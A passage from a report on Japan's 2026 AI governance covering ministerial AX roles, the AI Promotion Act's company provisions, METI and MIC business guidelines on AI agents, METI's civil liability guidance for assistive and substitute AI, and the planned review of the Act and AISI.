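By October Akazawa had a second AI role, which he had not held in July. The Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers*, in a version from late November 2026, names him as both METI minister and minister in charge of the "Social Implementation of AI Transformation (AX)". AX is the government's term for rebuilding work and organisations around AI. Toshiharu Furukawa had taken over AI strategy from Onoda, who remained minister for economic security, and Hiroshi Nakatsuka was responsible for regulatory reform.

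On 1 October Takaichi told Furukawa to work with Akazawa and Nakatsuka on three documents by the end of the year: a description of what AX should achieve, principles for reforming regulation to suit it, and an action plan to speed up the use of AI. She gave the instruction at the Japan Growth Strategy Council, not the AI Strategy Headquarters, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

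The work then went to another new body. The Cabinet created the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council on 20 October to replace an older council on digital reform, and it met for the first time two days later. Its chairs are the Chief Cabinet Secretary, Minoru Kihara, and Furukawa. According to 日本時事新聞, Kihara assigned the tasks as follows:

- Furukawa would describe the goals of AX for 2030 and write the principles, both by the end of the year. He would also review AI-related law, including the Act, without a stated deadline.
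- Furukawa and Nakatsuka would change regulations that stand in the way of combining human work with AI.
- Akazawa would produce an action plan with quick results by the end of the year.

Akazawa's assignment went well beyond the sectors METI usually oversees. The council's discussion paper called for short-term measures in medicine and nursing care, transport and construction, where labour is scarce. The health ministry and the land and transport ministry oversee most of these sectors. AI use in them was also low. In a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers, 8.9 percent of those in medicine, care and welfare said their employer used or was testing generative AI, compared with 12.4 percent in logistics and transport, 17.7 percent in construction and 46.8 percent in information and communications.

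The paper also called for spreading AI among small companies, a familiar area of work for METI. Akazawa argued that AI suits them because staff can instruct it in ordinary Japanese, whereas earlier digital projects needed programming languages. He suggested that AI could have the same effect for a small firm as hiring young office workers from the city.

Akazawa holds this wider role as a minister; the Act does not attach it to METI, and a future Prime Minister could give the AX post to someone else. While one person holds both posts, METI's minister has a say in how hospitals and building firms adopt AI, which Article 24 alone would not have given him.

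The council met again on 7 December. *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the council drew up an action plan with numerical targets for the effects of AI and digital technology in medicine, nursing and construction. In its interim report, the council set out a plan to formulate the principles as guidelines for all ministries, and called for new AI rules under which humans make the final decisions and bear final responsibility. The government will also examine more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances to see whether AI could take over checks that people now have to make in person or by eye, and intends to present its approach by March 2027. According to the timetable the Cabinet Office gave its expert panel in October, the council's final report is due around June 2027 and will feed into the third AI Basic Plan.

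## METI's guidelines under the Act and the 2026 review of the law

The AI Promotion Act left the AI Guidelines for Business in place and added a second, national set of guidelines. Both sets are voluntary. In 2026 the government began to consider whether the Act needed to change.

### What the Act asks of companies

Three articles bear most directly on companies:

- Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides AI products and services, or who uses AI in a business. They should try to use AI actively, and they must cooperate with the AI measures of national and local government.
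- Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines, in line with international norms, on developing and using AI appropriately.
- Article 16 requires the government to collect information on AI and to analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights. The government then gives companies guidance, advice and information based on what it has learned.

One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in the newsletter *日本の AI 法制*, describes Article 7 as effectively the only provision addressed to companies. Article 7 is worded more firmly than Articles 6 and 8, under which research bodies and citizens need only "endeavor" to cooperate. But the English text from Japanese Law Translation contains no fine, order or other sanction for a company that refuses to cooperate. Article 16 gives officials no power to demand documents or inspect premises. It assigns the work to "the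 national government", so the Act does not specify whether METI or another ministry would approach a company.

### Two sets of guidelines

The Cabinet Office gave the public one week in December 2025 to comment on the draft of the Article 13 guidelines. The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted them on 19 December at a ten-minute meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The English version, a provisional translation, is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). The two sets compare as follows:

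| | Article 13 guidelines | AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | AI Strategy Headquarters | METI and MIC |
| Legal basis | Article 13 of the Act | None of their own |
| Addressees | National and local government, research bodies, businesses, citizens | Companies that develop, provide or use AI |
| Content | General approach to appropriate AI, and points for research bodies and businesses, starting with AI governance | Ten principles, advice for each type of company, checklists, example cases |
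| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

In an earlier outline of the Article 13 guidelines, the Cabinet Office listed human-centricity, fairness, safety and transparency, all of which METI and MIC had already included in their own guidelines. The two sets of guidelines differ mainly in their audience. When the health ministry sent the Article 13 guidelines to the Japan Hospital Association in March 2026, it explained in the covering notice that they were meant to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone the Act covers.

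The Article 13 guidelines advise businesses to use international norms and standards and "various guidelines", but do not name the AI Guidelines for Business. According to METI's minutes, a member of its guidelines panel argued on 5 March 2026 that this advice gave METI's guidelines a kind of legal backing, though indirect and without penalties. The backing is weak because a general reference in one voluntary text does not oblige anyone to follow another.

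METI and MIC added a mention of the Act to the introduction of their guidelines in 2026. One panel member found the draft passage abrupt and wanted it to explain that the two sets of guidelines together play the central role. Another suggested that a future version 2.0 might show how the contents of the two sets correspond.

According to the minutes of its panel's meeting on 20 November 2025, METI said in the opening remarks that the business guidelines complement the Act by putting its basic policy into practice. (The minutes date the Act to July, although parliament passed it in May.) METI also acknowledged that the guidelines had grown too long, while parallel debates on intellectual property and related subjects continued. It therefore planned to spend the year making the guidelines easier to use, clarifying ambiguous terms and adding examples.

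### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

Version 1.1, from March 2025, classed discriminatory output as a technical risk. METI and MIC moved it to ethical and legal risks in version 1.2, published on 31 March 2026, because whether an output is discriminatory depends on legal and ethical judgement as well as on the technology.

The larger changes in version 1.2, which MIC and METI set out in slides dated 12 March, concern AI agents and physical AI. The ministries define an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out how to reach a goal, and acts on the physical world through motors or similar parts. The ministries warn that such systems can act in unintended ways, give attackers more ways to break in, and send internal data to outsiders.

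The new precautions vary by role:

- Developers should limit the data an agent handles and check that nobody has tampered with the model. The ministries also caution them that a language model's stated reasons are merely plausible text, and do not explain how it reached a decision.
- Providers should restrict the tools an agent can reach, give it only the permissions it needs, and build in points where a person decides.
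- Business users should check the record of an agent's actions regularly, and have a person judge any output that could cause serious harm.

Version 1.2 also clarifies who has which role. A company that trains a model further and then offers it as a service is both developer and provider. The term "agentic AI" appears only in a footnote, and the ministries postponed a full treatment of it until the following year. To help newcomers, METI prepared a short user guide, and MIC prepared a chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines.

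An organisation chart from MIC shows that METI runs its guidelines panel jointly with AISI and AISI's parent agency, so AISI took part in this work.

METI's panel did not settle how to divide responsibility between AI agents and people. Members raised the question in November 2025 and again in March 2026. One proposed asking who could have controlled each decision when it was made, since an agent may work through several companies' systems to finish one task. Another warned that human involvement does not always make AI safer and can remove the reason for using it. The panel left a more detailed discussion for the next year.

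### METI's work on civil liability

METI had meanwhile begun to examine civil liability for AI. In March 2025, several members of the panels on the business guidelines had asked for work on how developers, providers and users should share responsibility. A study group led by Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University, first met on 19 August 2025. Its ten members included Matsuo and Ema from the AI Strategy Council.

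The group set out to apply existing law rather than write new rules. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, a person who harms someone through negligence owes compensation. Negligence means the person could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to prevent it. Courts usually examine what a person decided or did, which is difficult when an AI system acts without anyone reviewing its output.

At the first meeting, participants disagreed about how far people should be able to trust accurate AI. According to METI's minutes, one argued that a duty to recheck everything would discourage companies from using systems that already match or exceed people at a particular task. An unnamed speaker replied that many civil law scholars seemed to think professionals such as lawyers must still make the final decision.

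METI published the final version on 9 April 2026, after about a month of public comment, and announced it in English as *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability in the Utilization* (2026). The guidance classifies AI by how people use it.

With assistive AI, a person makes the final decision and owes the same duty of care as they would without AI. A lawyer who loses a case by relying on fake court decisions in the AI's output would therefore probably be liable. The developer and provider would usually not be liable if they had clearly explained the system's limits and main risks.

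With substitute AI, the user relies on the output without reviewing each result. METI's full guidance sets two conditions. The AI must achieve something that would be impractical if a person had to review each result, such as handling a very large volume of work. It must also be at least as accurate and safe as an ordinary person doing the same job, although human checks elsewhere in the process can help it reach that standard. The user's duty then shifts from judging each output to designing and running the whole process properly.

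The group borrowed this idea from cases about cash machines. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a bank that had paid the wrong person had to show due care in setting up and managing the whole system. One of METI's examples applies the same reasoning to a firm that inspects bags with a system using AI and X-rays, which finds about 98 percent of foreign objects under certain conditions. According to METI's summary, if the firm built and ran the process carefully, it would probably not be negligent merely because the system missed one blade.

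The guidance creates no new law, and courts can disagree with it. METI left out open-source AI and cases where the developer, provider and user are three separate companies.

### An example: an agent gives a customer the wrong answer

METI's seventh case shows how the Act, the guidelines and civil law would work together. A company sells online courses and answers customers through an AI agent supplied by a software developer. When a customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public subsidy, the agent searches outside information and wrongly answers that it does. The customer enrols and later discovers that no subsidy is available.

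The Act gives the customer no right to compensation. If the government regarded the mistake as the result of an "inappropriate method" of using AI, it could analyse the case under Article 16 and advise both companies. Article 7 would require both to cooperate, but they would face no penalty for refusing.

The Article 13 guidelines would point the companies towards general aims such as safety and transparency. The more specific AI Guidelines for Business would have the developer, which is also the provider here, restrict the agent's tools and permissions and provide for human intervention. They would also have the seller, as the business user, review the agent's activity. Neither set provides compensation for the customer or penalties for a company that ignored the advice.

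The customer would need civil law for that. Japan's product liability law does not cover software on its own, so the customer would normally have to show negligence. METI thinks the result depends on the kind of AI:

- If the agent qualifies as substitute AI, a court would ask whether the seller chose an accurate enough system, passed difficult questions to staff, corrected known errors and told customers that an AI was answering. If the seller had taken reasonable measures, it might not be negligent even though the answer was wrong.
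- If the agent is only assistive, the seller should have had people checking its answers. Relying on a wrong answer about something so important to the purchase, or having too few staff to check, could make the seller liable.

The customer could also sue the developer. For substitute AI, the dispute would be about whether the developer designed the agent to handle outside information properly and told the seller where human involvement was needed. For assistive AI, it would mostly be about whether the developer had explained the agent's functions and risks.

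Proving any of this would be difficult because the companies hold most of the records and may try to withhold them as trade secrets. A court would then weigh the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. Courts can presume negligence only in exceptional circumstances. METI treats the case as a supplement to the others because it considers AI agents too new for anyone to say firmly who is liable.

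### How well the voluntary approach works

Critics of the business guidelines had long objected that companies can ignore them. By 2026, METI's own panel had also said that even willing companies struggled to use them. One member thought the text was too long and difficult for business users, who are its largest group of readers. Another doubted that people managing AI products would know what to do after reading the new user guide. Some companies could not tell whether they were developers, providers or users. Others were turning to international standards because Japan had so many guidelines.

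According to MIC and METI's draft user guide, companies told the ministries that they consult the guidelines when writing AI policies, drawing up checklists and preparing contracts. But these companies were already using the guidelines, so their answers do not show how many others ignore them. One panel member asked the ministries to measure whether their efforts to spread the guidelines were working.

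Supporters can point to how quickly the guidelines can be updated. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) calls them a "living document", and version 1.2 fits that description. Panel members asked for material on agents in November 2025, and the ministries published it about four months later without needing a vote in parliament. But the ministries postponed the hardest question, which is who is responsible for an agent's actions.

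Existing law also gives companies a reason to follow the guidelines. Under METI's liability guidance, whether a company complied does not by itself settle whether it was negligent. But if the company studied its risks and took reasonable precautions with the guidelines in mind, this should count in its favour. The guidelines can therefore affect who pays damages, even though they are voluntary and no regulator enforces them.

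Civil law can reach foreign companies too. Japanese courts may hear a claim if the harm occurred in Japan, or if the company does business there, for example by offering a service in Japanese. This partly answers doubts raised before the Act about whether Japan could make foreign companies follow its rules. Civil law helps people obtain compensation, but it does not give the government regular information about the most advanced models.

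A lawsuit also comes only after the harm, and many people would not sue over a lost course subsidy. One member of the liability group worried that if companies prefer to pay claimants rather than disclose evidence, others cannot learn from the failure. The member wanted the government to consider ways of collecting such information outside the courts. Article 16 provides for this kind of government research, but officials have to rely on cooperation to obtain the facts.

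### The review of the Act and of AISI

Guidelines and damages claims are even less effective against criminals who use AI. A June 2026 draft of the second AI Basic Plan listed AI-enabled cyberattacks as a concern, and in July Prime Minister Takaichi called for a review of the Act and a stronger AISI. The Act already provided for a review, but its supplementary provisions set no deadline. One Asia Lawyers Group notes that the second plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July, promised an "active and continual" review of AI rules, including the Act.

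In an emergency proposal of 19 December 2025, a subcommittee of the ruling LDP had already called for AISI to have a larger role. It wanted developers around the world to commission AISI to test their most advanced models before release. AISI would first work with other institutions and later build its own technical capacity. The subcommittee also wanted more cybersecurity specialists and used the British institute as its benchmark.

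Under this proposal, AISI would need developers' consent to test their models. Better staff and equipment would make its evaluations more useful, but would not let it test a model without that consent. The review of the Act should consider whether to give a public body that power.

In October, 日本時事新聞 reported plans for a seven-member working group to discuss amending the Act. The group was due to start on 28 October 2026 and reports to the government's expert panel on AI strategy, not to METI. The minister in charge of the legal review is Furukawa, not METI's Akazawa.

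METI's position on the amendments is unclear. Its guidelines panel discussed how the guidelines relate to the Act, but the panel's minutes from November and March contain no call for penalties or new duties. The liability guidance restates the policy from before the Act, which was to rely first on existing law and soft law. METI published the guidance in April, before Takaichi called for the review, so it is weak evidence of what the ministry wants now.

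The AI and digital reform council has called for rules that leave final decisions to humans, which could directly affect METI's work. Under METI's liability guidance, some systems can act without a person approving each output, as long as a company designs and supervises the process properly. These positions are compatible if supervising the process counts as making the final decision. If the new rules require a person to approve every important output, METI will have to revise its account of substitute AI.
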